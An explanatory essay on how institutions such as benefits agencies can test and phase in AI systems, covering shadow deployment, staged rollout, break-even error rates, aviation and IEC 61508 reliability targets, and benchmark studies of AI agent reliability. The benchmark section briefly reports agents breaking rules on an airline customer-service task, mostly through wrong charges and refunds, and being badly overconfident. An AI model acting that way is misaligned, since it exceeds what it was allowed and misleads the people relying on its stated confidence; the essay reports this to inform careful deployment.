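# Reliability Requirements for AI in High-Stakes Institutions, and Parallel Running as a Safeguard

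## What parallel running, shadow deployment and staged rollout are

In parallel running, an institution replacing one system with another operates both on the same cases for a time, compares their results, and keeps the old system available in case the new one fails. Businesses did this with accounting software long before anyone did it with artificial intelligence. In shadow deployment, the most cautious form of parallel running, the new system processes live cases, but its output is logged and affects nothing. Hospitals call this a silent trial. In a staged rollout, the new system decides real cases, first for a small share of users and then for larger shares if no faults appear.

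Suppose a benefits agency decides 20,000 claims a week. Programmed rules handle the simple ones and caseworkers decide the rest. The agency would like an AI system to decide all of them. This is more ambitious than the pilot described in GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026), in which the tools help staff interpret the rules of SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. A faulty AI system can repeat the same mistake in every similar claim from the first day, whereas a tired caseworker makes mistakes one claim at a time, so the agency wants good evidence that the system is reliable before it switches.

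### Why a test score is not enough

Suppose the AI system reproduces the recorded decision on 98% of a large set of past claims. Its error rate, the share of cases it gets wrong, would then seem to be 2%, or 400 claims a week. (For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count errors per hour of operation instead.) Whether the agency can accept 400 errors a week depends on its error tolerance, the highest error rate at which using the system is still worthwhile or permitted. That tolerance depends on the consequences of the errors.

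The 400 errors could be payments a few dollars short, which the agency can correct the next month, or refusals to people with no other income. They could also be false accusations of fraud, which are worse. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Michigan's labour department deployed a model in 2013 to identify fraudulent unemployment claims, which led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. Errors can also be concentrated in one group of claimants. If self-employed people file 600 of the 20,000 claims, a system that gets two-thirds of theirs wrong and every other claim right is still 98% accurate.

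Next year's claims will also differ from last year's. A case study of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, by the health-AI coalition CHAI (2026) describes rule changes under which states may have to check compliance quarterly or more often, using new kinds of evidence such as employment records and proofs of exemption. A system's score on files from before such a change is weak evidence of how well it will handle documents that rarely appear in those files. This is one reason to distinguish average accuracy from reliability, which is how dependably a system does its intended job over a stated period under stated conditions.

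A more serious problem with the 98% is that it depends on the recorded decisions being correct. Software testers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a system when there is no practical way to know the correct output. This is almost the norm with AI. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk on building Microsoft's Azure Copilot, Burns (2025) observes that a release rarely gives a clear signal of "working" or "broken". A new model improves some answers and worsens others, and engineers can only judge it in aggregate.

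At a benefits agency, the right answer in a case may exist but be hard to establish. Magesh and colleagues worked with Colorado's unemployment insurance office, where finding out why someone left a job can take weeks of questions to the claimant and the former employer. Adjudicators differed so much that comparing separate groups of them was infeasible, so the researchers had each adjudicator alternate between working with and without AI help. Past decisions are also an unreliable standard for checking an AI system. Magesh and colleagues cite estimated error rates of 20–40% in federal workers' compensation and a figure of 44% for incorrect SNAP denials. The SNAP figure comes from a federal series on "case and procedural" errors, so it probably counts faulty procedure as well as wrong outcomes. Even so, when an AI system's output differs from a past decision, either may be wrong, and a system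 trained on such decisions may have learned their mistakes.

The agency lacks ground truth, meaning the correct answer for a case, which someone has established independently of both systems. Senior reviewers could provide it for a sample of claims every week, but not for 20,000.

### Four ways to change over

The textbook methods differ mainly in who is exposed when the new system errs, and in how easily the institution can retreat.

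| Method | How the switch happens | Who bears the new system's errors | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct changeover | Everything moves from the old system to the new one at a single moment | Every claimant, from the first day | Poor: the agency must revive a system it has just switched off |
| Phased adoption | One function moves after another, say renewals first and new claims later | Everyone who uses a function that has moved | Good at first, harder with each phase |
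| Pilot | One office or county moves completely | Claimants in that county | Good while the other offices still run the old system |
| Parallel running | Both systems process the same claims, and at first only the old one's decisions count | No claimant, until the new system begins to decide | Good for as long as the agency maintains both |

Direct changeover is the cheapest method and sometimes the only possible one, for instance where two programs cannot share a database. Parallel running is the most expensive, because staff may have to enter and check everything twice. The extra money mostly pays for a workable way back to the old system, shown in the last column of the table. Without one, the problems caused by a bad switch can last for years, as they did with Canada's Phoenix payroll system after 2016.

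These methods are not interchangeable. The US Department of Agriculture helps pay for the computer systems states use to run SNAP. Its letter to state agencies, USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Requirement to Conduct Live Pilot Test in SNAP System Implementations* (2016), rejects "parallel processing" as a substitute for a pilot, which some states had wanted to offer. In parallel processing, staff enter a case into the old system and then into the new one and compare the results. The old system remains the official record and keeps sending data to outside partners, including whoever issues the benefits. The department wants the new system to handle the pilot area's full caseload in live operation, usually for three months or more, because comparing results doesn't show whether the connections to other systems work or whether the software suits how the office works.

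The letter also rules out pilots that handle only some of the area's cases, which is a problem for rollouts staged by percentage. Sending 1% of claims across a state to the new system may well expose wrong decisions, but it cannot show whether a county office can handle a busy day relying on that system alone. An agency that wants both kinds of evidence has to plan for both a percentage rollout and a pilot that covers all of an area's cases.

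### The full sequence

Institutions usually combine these methods. For AI systems that control telecommunications networks and other critical equipment, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with tests on held-out data, then moves to simulation and replay, shadow mode, a limited live release and finally full use. Five steps are enough for the benefits agency.

The agency first tests the system on claims it has already decided, to see whether it can do the work at all. Federal rules for SNAP systems, published in the eCFR, require a state to write its test plan before testing starts and to name the specific results that would end the testing phase and the people who verify them. A test on past cases costs little and can run overnight, but it can also make the new system look better than it is. In the Colorado project, quality reviewers who did not know who or what had written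 each draft compared follow-up questions written by the AI model alone with those staff had actually sent at the time. They preferred the model's questions in 54% of 90 comparisons and the old ones in 31%. This result does not by itself justify adoption, because reviewers also preferred the questions of adjudicators who worked without AI during the trial to the old ones, by 56% to 26%, and giving adjudicators the AI tool produced no measurable gain in average quality or speed. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants were unusually skilled, had more time than the backlog normally allows, or took extra care because they were in a trial. Any of these would make the old questions easy to beat, but they cannot be separated in a study of eight adjudicators whom managers had helped to select.

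The next stage, shadow deployment, tests whether the AI system behaves on live claims as it did on old ones. The system receives each claim as it arrives and records a decision. The caseworker settles the claim in the usual way, without seeing that decision.

Allegheny County's human services department ran such a test on a model meant to direct rental assistance to tenants facing eviction. According to *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024), the model produced a list of 100 people in September 2022 while staff continued with the existing process. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, close to the 20% that tests on past data had suggested. The existing process missed 17 people on the list who had neither asked for help nor received it and became homeless. The live run also ruled out an error found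 in the earlier work. Whether a resident's age was an estimate had appeared to be a strong predictor, but only because the database overwrote estimated ages when people later came into contact with social services. The past data therefore included information recorded after the date of the prediction, which live data cannot contain.

The Allegheny researchers could compare the model's predictions with what later happened, although shelter use was only a proxy for homelessness because some homeless people never use a shelter. A benefits agency mostly can't make this comparison, because nobody learns whether a refused claimant was eligible unless the claimant appeals. The old process also affected the measurement in Allegheny. Twelve people on the list received rental assistance, which may have kept some of them housed, so the researchers regard 22 as a lower bound on the model's accuracy,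 provided that the assistance works.

How much a shadow stage adds to ordinary testing will vary. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured it for upgrades to embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a body such as a robot's. In that experiment, isolated tests caught 60% of the detected faults and the shadow stage caught the other 40%. One kind of fault, unstable retrying, never appeared in isolated tests because it depended on live timing. A benefits agency should not expect the same split, but it has the same reason to run a shadow stage, since some faults occur only under live conditions.

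Sources differ on what a shadow run can assess. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which covers language models in clinical and research software, recommends shadow deployment for high-risk uses and says it can assess the effect on workflow, among other things. The Department of Agriculture's position on parallel processing suggests otherwise and seems sounder here, because nobody acts on an output that is only logged. If the AI system would have asked a claimant a different question, the shadow run doesn't record the claimant's reply, so it can't show what would have followed. It also doesn't show when caseworkers would trust or overrule the system.

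The system eventually has to decide real claims, and in a staged rollout it starts with a small share of them. The agency might begin with 1%, or 200 a week. If the error rate is 2%, about four people a week would then receive a wrong decision, compared with 400 after a direct changeover. Engineers call the first small release a canary, while CSIRO's *Continuous Deployment for RAI*, guidance on responsible AI from Australia's national science agency, uses the term phased deployment. A staged rollout shows how the decisions affect claimants and staff once they take effect. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), Amanda Renteria, who heads the nonprofit Code for America, recommends trying a programme in small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. Such a drop is a useful warning because an agency can see it without knowing the right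 answer to any single claim, but no drop would appear if wrongful approvals balanced the wrongful refusals.

A rollout also needs a rule for stopping. Rollback means returning to the old system after the new one has begun to decide cases. *Statement 36* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI calls for an automatic return to the last stable version after a predefined critical failure, and leaves other failures for people to analyse. Rollback affects only future claims. People the agency has already wrongly refused can go months without money, even if they later regain eligibility. The agency therefore needs a list of every claim the new system decided so that it can reopen them.

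If the shares reach 100%, the agency enters the fourth step, full use with the old system on standby. This step tests whether the new system can handle everything at once, including a change in the law or a factory closure that leads thousands of people to file in the same week. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *FNS SNAP Eligibility System Go Live Requirements* (2023) requires states to describe in what circumstances and for how long they would fall back to the old system, and to identify who decides. The old system is hard to keep ready. Unless it receives a copy of each new decision, it will be weeks out of date when the agency turns to it. The old system also includes caseworkers, who may have found other jobs.

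In the last step, the institution decides whether the evidence is good enough to retire the old system and give up the option of returning to it. Exit criteria are the conditions, fixed in advance, that the new system must meet before the institution switches the old one off. The federal requirements set similar conditions for the earlier move from pilot to statewide use. They give "no outstanding critical defects" as an example and call for payment accuracy statistically comparable to results before the conversion. The accuracy standard is therefore based on the old system's performance, which may be mediocre.

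### Finding faults, estimating a rate, keeping a way back

One phrase, parallel running, covers three different jobs, and a run that does one of them well may do another badly.

A single claim can reveal a fault. If the AI system reads a monthly wage as a weekly one even once, the agency has found a defect that may affect thousands of people. Reviewers therefore examine claims on which the two systems disagree, and they look for unusual cases more than typical ones. This is still a lot of work, since disagreement on 5% of claims would mean 1,000 reviews a week.

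Estimating an error rate requires a random sample of claims with ground truth, including claims on which the systems agree. Suppose reviewers check all 1,000 disagreements among 20,000 claims and find the AI system wrong in 300. Its error rate is then at least 1.5%, but it could be much higher because nobody checked the other 19,000 claims. Any of those could contain a shared error, where both systems give the same wrong answer. This comparison uses the old system as a pseudo-oracle, a substitute answer key that contains errors of its own.

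The agency can keep the option of returning to the old system without comparing its decisions with the new one's. It needs the old software to run, its records to be current and trained people to operate it. If the agency let its caseworkers go on the day of the switch, it couldn't go back, even after a year of collecting comparisons. For a benefits agency, keeping this option is probably the most expensive of the jobs, since it means paying people to stay ready for claims that, if all goes well, they will never decide.

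## How much error a use can tolerate

The agency can make a first estimate of its error tolerance with a short calculation that measures the cost of wrong decisions and the savings from automation on the same scale.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose automation saves an amount s on every case, and the system gets a share p of cases wrong. Someone catches an error in time with probability q, and repairing it then costs r. An error that nobody catches in time does harm H. The average error therefore costs qr + (1 − q)H. Automation pays for itself as long as p times that cost stays below s, so the highest tolerable error rate is

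p* = s / (qr + (1 − q)H)

The table applies the formula to two uses, with invented inputs.

| | Code suggestion | Benefit decision |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per case (s) | $0.50 | $20 |
| Chance of catching an error in time (q) | 95% | 20% |
| Cost of repairing a caught error (r) | $1 | $50 |
| Harm from a missed error (H) | $20 | $20,000 |
| Average cost of an error | $1.95 | $16,010 |
| Break-even error rate | about 26% | about 0.12% |

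A programmer can tolerate a wrong suggestion one time in four, because a test usually exposes it and it is easy to delete. The benefits system can tolerate errors in only about one claim in 800, or 25 of the agency's 20,000 weekly claims. A system that got 2% wrong would save $400,000 a week but cause about $6.4 million in harm and repairs.

These results are only as accurate as the guess for H. If a missed error in a benefit case does $5,000 of harm, the tolerance rises to 0.5%, and if it does $100,000 of harm, it falls to 0.025%. The formula is therefore more useful for distinguishing a use that tolerates 26% errors from one that tolerates 0.1% than for setting a precise limit. The catch rate also has a large effect. If the agency caught about 95% of errors in time, as the programmer does, it could break even at a 2% error rate. But errors are easier for the programmer to catch, because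 faulty code often fails when it runs, while a wrongly refused claimant's file can look much like that of a rightly refused one.

The break-even rate can also help the agency choose which claims to automate. Sending a claim to a caseworker gives up a $20 saving, and a wrong decision costs $16,010 on average. If caseworkers made no mistakes, the agency should send them every claim where the AI system's chance of being wrong exceeds 0.12%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, consider a system to be behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. That only helps if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this separately from accuracy, for instance by checking whether tasks attempted with 80% confidence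 succeed 80% of the time. The agency would need confidence to match accuracy at around 99.9%, where a small mismatch could wipe out the saving.

### When the old process also makes errors

The calculation so far assumes that caseworkers are always right. If they also make errors, switching to the AI system removes those errors. When a caseworker's error costs as much as the system's, the break-even rate is the caseworkers' error rate plus the figure from the formula. If caseworkers are wrong on 3% of claims, the agency could tolerate an error rate of 3.12% from the system. A system with a 2% error rate would make 200 fewer wrong decisions a week than the caseworkers and also save money.

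A change in the old error rate alone therefore turns the same system from a clear failure into a clear success, and the agency probably doesn't know that rate well. The savings add only 0.12 percentage points to the tolerance, while an estimate of the caseworkers' error rate could easily be wrong by a whole point. For decisions with this much at stake, the economic question is nearly the same as whether the new system's errors do less harm than the old one's. For code suggestions, the savings add 26 points, so the programmer's own error rate matters much less.

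Errors by caseworkers and by the AI system may also differ in cost. Suppose the agency catches half of its caseworkers' errors in time, because colleagues can ask the person who decided, but only a fifth of the AI system's. A caseworker's error then costs $10,025 on average, compared with $16,010 for an error by the AI system. If caseworkers are wrong on 5% of claims, the AI system can be wrong on only about 3.3%, compared with 5.12% if the costs were equal.

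An old process that makes many errors is also a poor standard for its replacement. Under the break-even rule, a workers' compensation office at the low end of the federal estimates could adopt an AI system that gets one decision in five wrong, because the old process did no better. That error rate would be a good reason to replace the old process, but hardly a reason to accept the same rate from the new one.

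### What an average leaves out

At the break-even rate in the first benefits example, the agency saves $400,000 a week. It catches five of its 25 wrong decisions, and the other 20 claimants lose $20,000 each, which also comes to $400,000. The agency could compensate them out of its savings only if it knew who they were, but nobody caught these errors in time. A payment six months late also cannot undo some losses, such as an eviction. Even with a larger H, the calculation still allows enough small savings to outweigh such a loss.

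Legal rights also limit this kind of trade. A claimant who meets the conditions for a benefit is entitled to it, however much the agency would save by making slightly more errors. The claimant may also be entitled to reasons, but under the formula, a refusal counts as correct if the outcome is correct, whatever led to it. Pan and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a right answer reached through invalid reasoning is a failure. Their definition fits decisions that people can appeal, since a claimant can't usefully contest reasons that had nothing to do with the result.

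Recidiviz is a nonprofit that builds software for prisons and probation services. In *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, Inagaki (2026) writes that overall improvement does not justify worse outcomes for any individual. If a person stays at the wrong custody level because the software misrepresented something they said, Recidiviz counts that as a failure however well the tool works for everyone else. Taken literally, this rule would forbid almost any change, because a new system will nearly always get some cases wrong that the old one got right. Recidiviz does release its tools, but it sets separate limits for different kinds of error, so that a drop in minor errors can't hide a rise in dangerous ones. An output is "BAD" if it could lead to the wrong official response, such as a note that a client uses drugs when the client said the opposite. It is "PARTIAL" if its errors cause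 inconvenience without that risk.

The benefits agency could do something similar. Suppose a wrongly approved claim does $1,500 of harm if nobody catches it, with the other inputs unchanged. The average wrong approval then costs $1,210, so the agency could tolerate wrong approvals on about 1.7% of claims if the system made no other kind of error. If the system also makes wrong refusals, both kinds of error count against the same $20. Wrong approvals on 1% of claims would use $12.10, leaving $7.90 to cover wrong refusals on about 0.05% of claims, or ten a week. A single accuracy score can't show whether the system stays within those limits.

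The formula also ignores how errors cluster. Unlike a team of caseworkers, an AI system might make no errors for most of the year, until an update causes it to wrongly refuse every self-employed claimant for two weeks, at 600 a week. If that happens once every 48 weeks, it averages 25 errors a week, which is the break-even number. But 1,200 wrongful refusals in two weeks could overwhelm the appeals staff who would otherwise have caught some of them, which would lower the catch rate.

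One advantage of clustering is that a sudden wave of identical refusals is easier to notice than 25 scattered ones, and once somebody finds the fault, the agency can pull every affected claim from its records at once. A fault that affects too few people each week to be noticed is more dangerous. It can go on for years, and a single system can affect a great many people, as Michigan's did when it falsely accused people of fraud.

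### Numerical targets in aviation and industry

Safety engineers limit how often a failure may happen based on how bad it would be, regardless of what the equipment saves. For example, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on certifying large airliners, sorts failure conditions by severity and sets an allowed probability for each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most on the order of |
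|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ (a reference value that needs no analysis) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion |

The last figure, often quoted as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, applies to each failure condition separately, and an aircraft can have many. The FAA traces the number to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore wanted fewer than one such accident per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard proved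 impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion flight hours.

A hypothetical fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 450 million hours. At the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, a single failure condition would occur 0.45 times on average over the fleet's life. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", a condition that nobody expects to occur in the life of all aircraft of that type. A hundred such conditions would produce 45 occurrences on average. The FAA says that its values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No test programme could fly enough hours to observe a rate that low.

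A second rule is that no single failure may lead to catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. The FAA treats a set of failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so three flight computers running the same faulty program would give little protection. Similarly, a benefits agency that has one AI model decide claims and a copy of it check them has something close to a single point of failure. If two checkers each missed 10% of errors independently, only 1% would get past both, but if they missed the same errors, 10% would. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would greatly underestimate how often they all fail at once.

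IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems outside aviation, such as emergency shutdown systems and railway signals. An overview from the standard's publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission, also lists medical devices and decision-support tools "where erroneous results affect safety" (IEC, 2022), so some hospital software could fall within its scope. The standard assigns each safety function, such as opening a valve when pressure gets too high, one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The certification company Intertek (2026) reproduces the target for each level from the 2010 edition.

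| Level | Low demand: average probability of a dangerous failure when called on | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Low demand means that the function has to act no more than once a year. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ for SIL 4 on demand, but the IEC's own figures for risk reduction agree with the table's 10⁻⁵. The required level depends on how often danger arises and how much risk people will tolerate. In the IEC's worked example, an accident that would kill one person happens about once every ten years without protection. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 cuts this to once every 800 years. Such a function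 can fail on no more than one demand in 80, or 1.25%, which puts it in SIL 1.

The two columns use different units, so a percentage of cases needs converting to a rate per hour before the two are compared. Confusing them can make a system look far safer than it is. The benefits system decides 20,000 claims a week, so the hourly scale is the relevant one. With an error rate of 0.12% per claim, the system makes about 0.15 errors an hour, or one every seven hours, while the weakest SIL 1 target is 0.00001 an hour. Reading the same 0.12% on the low-demand scale would wrongly place the system in SIL 2. The system may still be acceptable, since a wrong refusal is usually less serious than the deaths and injuries that the standard aims to prevent.

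An AI system's mistakes also differ from the breakdowns that engineers can count most easily. The IEC separates random hardware failures, which come from wear, from systematic failures, which come from wrong specifications, software errors and human mistakes. It attributes the idea of integrity levels to the importance of systematic failures. It cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, which found that specification was the primary cause in 44% and that more than 60% of the failures were built in before the system entered service. A spare part protects against wear, but a second copy of a system doesn't protect against a wrong rule, because both copies follow it.

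Aviation doesn't rely on a failure probability for this kind of mistake either. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", meaning planned checks on the requirements, the design and the finished product that become more rigorous with the severity of the possible consequences. A hospital or benefits agency that wrote "one in a billion" into a contract for an AI system would be borrowing a number that aviation applies only to statistically controllable hazards, without the fail-safe design and development checks that go with it. The ranking by severity and the rule about single failures are more useful to borrow.

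### Whether requirements should rise with autonomy

The catch rate in the break-even formula depends on how much the system does without a person. A caseworker who reviews an AI system's draft decision can stop an error before it reaches the claimant, but if the system decides alone, the claimant has to discover the error. This is the main argument for demanding a lower error rate as autonomy rises. Rabanser and colleagues note that the autonomy that makes AI agents useful also makes their failures serious. Pan and colleagues add that the requirements should become broader as well as stricter. A system that acts by itself also has to use its tools correctly, stay within its permissions and stop when it should.

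Recidiviz's rollout of a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings with people on probation or in custody follows this logic. In the first phase, one or two officers use it for at most 20 meetings a week, and Recidiviz staff review every output within two business days. The second phase allows 50 meetings and keeps full review. In the third, the limit rises to 200, and staff review 10% of outputs, including everything an automated checker flags. At general release, there is no limit on volume, the checker covers every output, and people review only a sample. The permitted rates of outputs rated BAD or PARTIAL fall at each step, though Inagaki does not give the figures. Even full review may come too late for some errors, because an officer could act on a faulty note before staff review it.

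How much stricter the requirement should become depends on how good the reviewers are. The next table shows the break-even rate for the benefit decision, recalculated with the original saving, repair cost and harm. The calculation assumes that only reviewers catch errors, that they choose claims at random and that their time is free.

| Share of claims reviewed | Reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see | Reviewers catch 50% |
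|---|---|---|
| All | 0.98% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| None | 0.10% | 0.10% |

With good reviewers, full review lets the agency tolerate nearly ten times as many errors as no review. If checking a claim costs $5, the saving drops to $15 and the tolerable error rate under full review drops from 0.98% to 0.73%. Reviewing a random tenth of claims barely raises the tolerable rate, so it helps measure the error rate but protects few claimants. Recidiviz's 10% should do better because it includes all the flagged outputs, provided the checker flags the right ones.

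The right-hand column represents the objection that reviewers miss many errors. If they catch only half, removing them lowers the tolerance from 0.20% to 0.10%, and most of the supposed difference between an assistant and an autonomous system disappears. The objection implies that requirements for supervised systems are often too lax, because institutions assume reviewers catch errors that in fact get through. It does not defeat the argument that requirements should rise with autonomy.

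For a similar human check, HSE assumes that a plant operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, and that exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training may improve this to one in a hundred at best. Even one in ten is probably too optimistic for someone reviewing benefit decisions. An alarm prompts the operator, but the reviewer has to notice unprompted that a plausible decision is wrong. People also tend to accept what an automated system suggests (automation bias).

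The FAA doesn't think such estimates are feasible for flight crews. It lets manufacturers count on a pilot's response if the pilot will recognise the problem and has time to deal with it without an excessive workload, but it doesn't let them use that response as a replacement for sound design. A benefits agency can get an estimate more easily, because it handles thousands of similar cases a week, whereas cockpit emergencies are rare. It could plant known errors among the drafts, count how many the reviewers correct, and use the result instead of a guess. The reviewers shouldn't know which drafts are tests, and the agency would have to remove any planted errors they missed before those errors reached a claimant.

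An agency can also reduce the harm from errors by limiting what the system may decide alone. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an AI agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority as if it were an "untrusted service account", a login for software that nobody fully trusts. The benefits agency might let the system approve claims but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. On the invented figures, the agency could then tolerate errors in the automated part on about 1.7% of claims instead of 0.12%, provided caseworkers examined the refusals afresh. The higher figure also depends on how the agency treats overpayments. If it demands the money back years later, with penalties, a wrong approval could do as much harm as a wrong refusal.

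## What laboratory tests say about the reliability of current AI

A benefits agency that can tolerate an error on only one claim in 800 will want to know how close current AI systems come to that rate. The cheapest evidence comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers give a system tasks with known answers. They usually run each task once and report the share completed, which gives little information about how the system behaves when it fails.

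Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure more than that by testing 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran as an agent, meaning it worked through a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database.

The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file reading and calculation, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent runs an airline's customer service desk. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state, for example with the right booking changed. Of the 50 airline tasks, 24 had wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions, so they kept the other 26.

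Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with instructions reworded as a hurried user might write them, with tool data in a different format, and with simulated tool failures such as timeouts. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

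### Four dimensions of reliability

From these runs, the researchers scored four dimensions:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by a similar route and at a similar cost.
- **Robustness** is how much of its accuracy survives rewording, reformatting and tool failures. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to when it is right.
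- **Safety** is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0.

Suppose two systems each decide five claims five times, and both are right 60% of the time. System A always gets the same three claims right and the other two wrong, so it scores 1 for consistency. System B gets every claim right in three runs out of five, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. The agency could look for what A's two failures have in common and send such claims to caseworkers. It could not do this with B. But A makes just as many errors as B, and it will repeat each one for everyone in the same position.

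Five runs are also too few to show much about how consistent a system is on a single claim. A system that gets a claim right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting it right in all five runs and so appearing perfectly consistent.

The agency can use this kind of test even when it doesn't know the right answers. If a system approves a claim in three runs and refuses it in two, at least two of the five decisions must be wrong, whatever the right answer is. If that happened on 5% of claims, the overall error rate would be at least 2%. Identical answers would be much weaker evidence of reliability, since a system can make the same mistake in all five runs.

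### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach the same task.

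The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave out safety because an average could hide a rare but severe violation. That is sensible, but it means the score omits an area in which recent models improved a lot. The newest leading models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which should worry an agency that pays out money.

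Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, also improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. But it started low, and every model was still badly overconfident on τ-bench.

Even a well-calibrated system may not show which of its decisions are wrong. A system that is 98% confident about each of the agency's 20,000 claims, and right on 98% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 400 wrong decisions. To help find them, the system must be less confident on the claims it gets wrong, which researchers call discrimination. On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the latest models. On τ-bench it generally improved, but for most models, setting aside the least confident answers still worked no better than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.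 An agency that plans to send uncertain claims to caseworkers should therefore test on its own claims whether the system is less confident when it is wrong.

Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed, though this part of the test may have been easy. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. In their published outline of the code, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. If the experiments followed that outline, retries fixed about 90% of the faults before the agent had to deal with them, and only about 2% of calls failed for good.

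Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Most leading models still did well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. The airline desk in τ-bench allows only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misunderstanding, whereas misreading a GAIA question can send a web search in the wrong direction from the start. Benefit claims probably fall between the two, since the forms are structured but claimants explain in their own words why they left a job.

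When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability and safety scores improved for almost every model. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The agency would have the same problem if it used its own past decisions to score an AI system.

### Whether better models make these measurements unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) for each benchmark, and the same model might behave differently in another. The AI judge that scored safety has its own reliability problems. They set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The 26 airline tasks are far too few to measure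 error rates near 0.1%.

As long as models make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as systems A and B do, so reliability needs its own measures. A deeper objection is that these measures are redundant because a capable enough model will also be reliable. The researchers accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

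The objection becomes strong well before a system is perfect, because a very accurate system has little room to be inconsistent. At 60% accuracy, outcome consistency can be as low as 0.04, but at 99% accuracy the formula cannot give less than 0.96. The consistency score may therefore become uninformative as models improve. But at 99% accuracy a benefits agency would still make 200 wrong decisions a week, and it would need to know whether those fell on the same kind of claimant every time. High accuracy on one set of wordings also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another.

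### The price of a higher success rate

A different kind of test shows how much less AI agents can do when the standard for reliability is stricter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task that agents can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human expert takes. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the agent would probably succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

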